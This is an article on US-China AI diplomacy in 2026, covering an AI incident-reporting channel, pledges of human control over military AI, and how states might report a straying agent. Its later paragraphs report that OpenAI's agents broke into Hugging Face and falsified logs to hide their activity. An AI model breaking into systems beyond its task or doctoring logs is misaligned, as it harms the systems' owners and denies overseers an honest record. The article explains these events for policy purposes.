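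The Trump administration and the Chinese government announced a broader dialogue in September 2026. They promised to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's name for AI, "Super Intelligence". According to China's commerce ministry, the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations and is led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, neither of whom commands military forces.

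The agenda could still bring the two subjects together. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists out-of-control agents and military use among the shared concerns. A commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that the two countries first agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report.

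Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Taken literally, the first part would rule out the automatic mode of a Phalanx gun, while the second might allow almost any autonomous weapon whose individual shots are too small to count as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack, and the administration has not said which.

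It is also unclear how far China shares Bessent's account. China's summary of the meeting includes a promise to keep AI under human control but no limits on military systems. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions the military understanding. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin and agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

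The incident channel is more promising because it doesn't require either government to give up a weapon. Suppose agents in an American test broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other.

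An incident involving a military AI agent would be harder to report than one involving a commercial agent. A government that reported its agent had strayed might have to admit that the agent existed and reveal which network it was meant to attack. Its rival might also suspect a cover story. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, but the victim of an intrusion can't always tell which it has suffered. She thinks both countries' leaders should learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

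The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Whatever they decide, a ministry that buys a cyber agent could prepare for such a call by keeping a full record of what the agent does. It should store the record where the agent can't reach it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.
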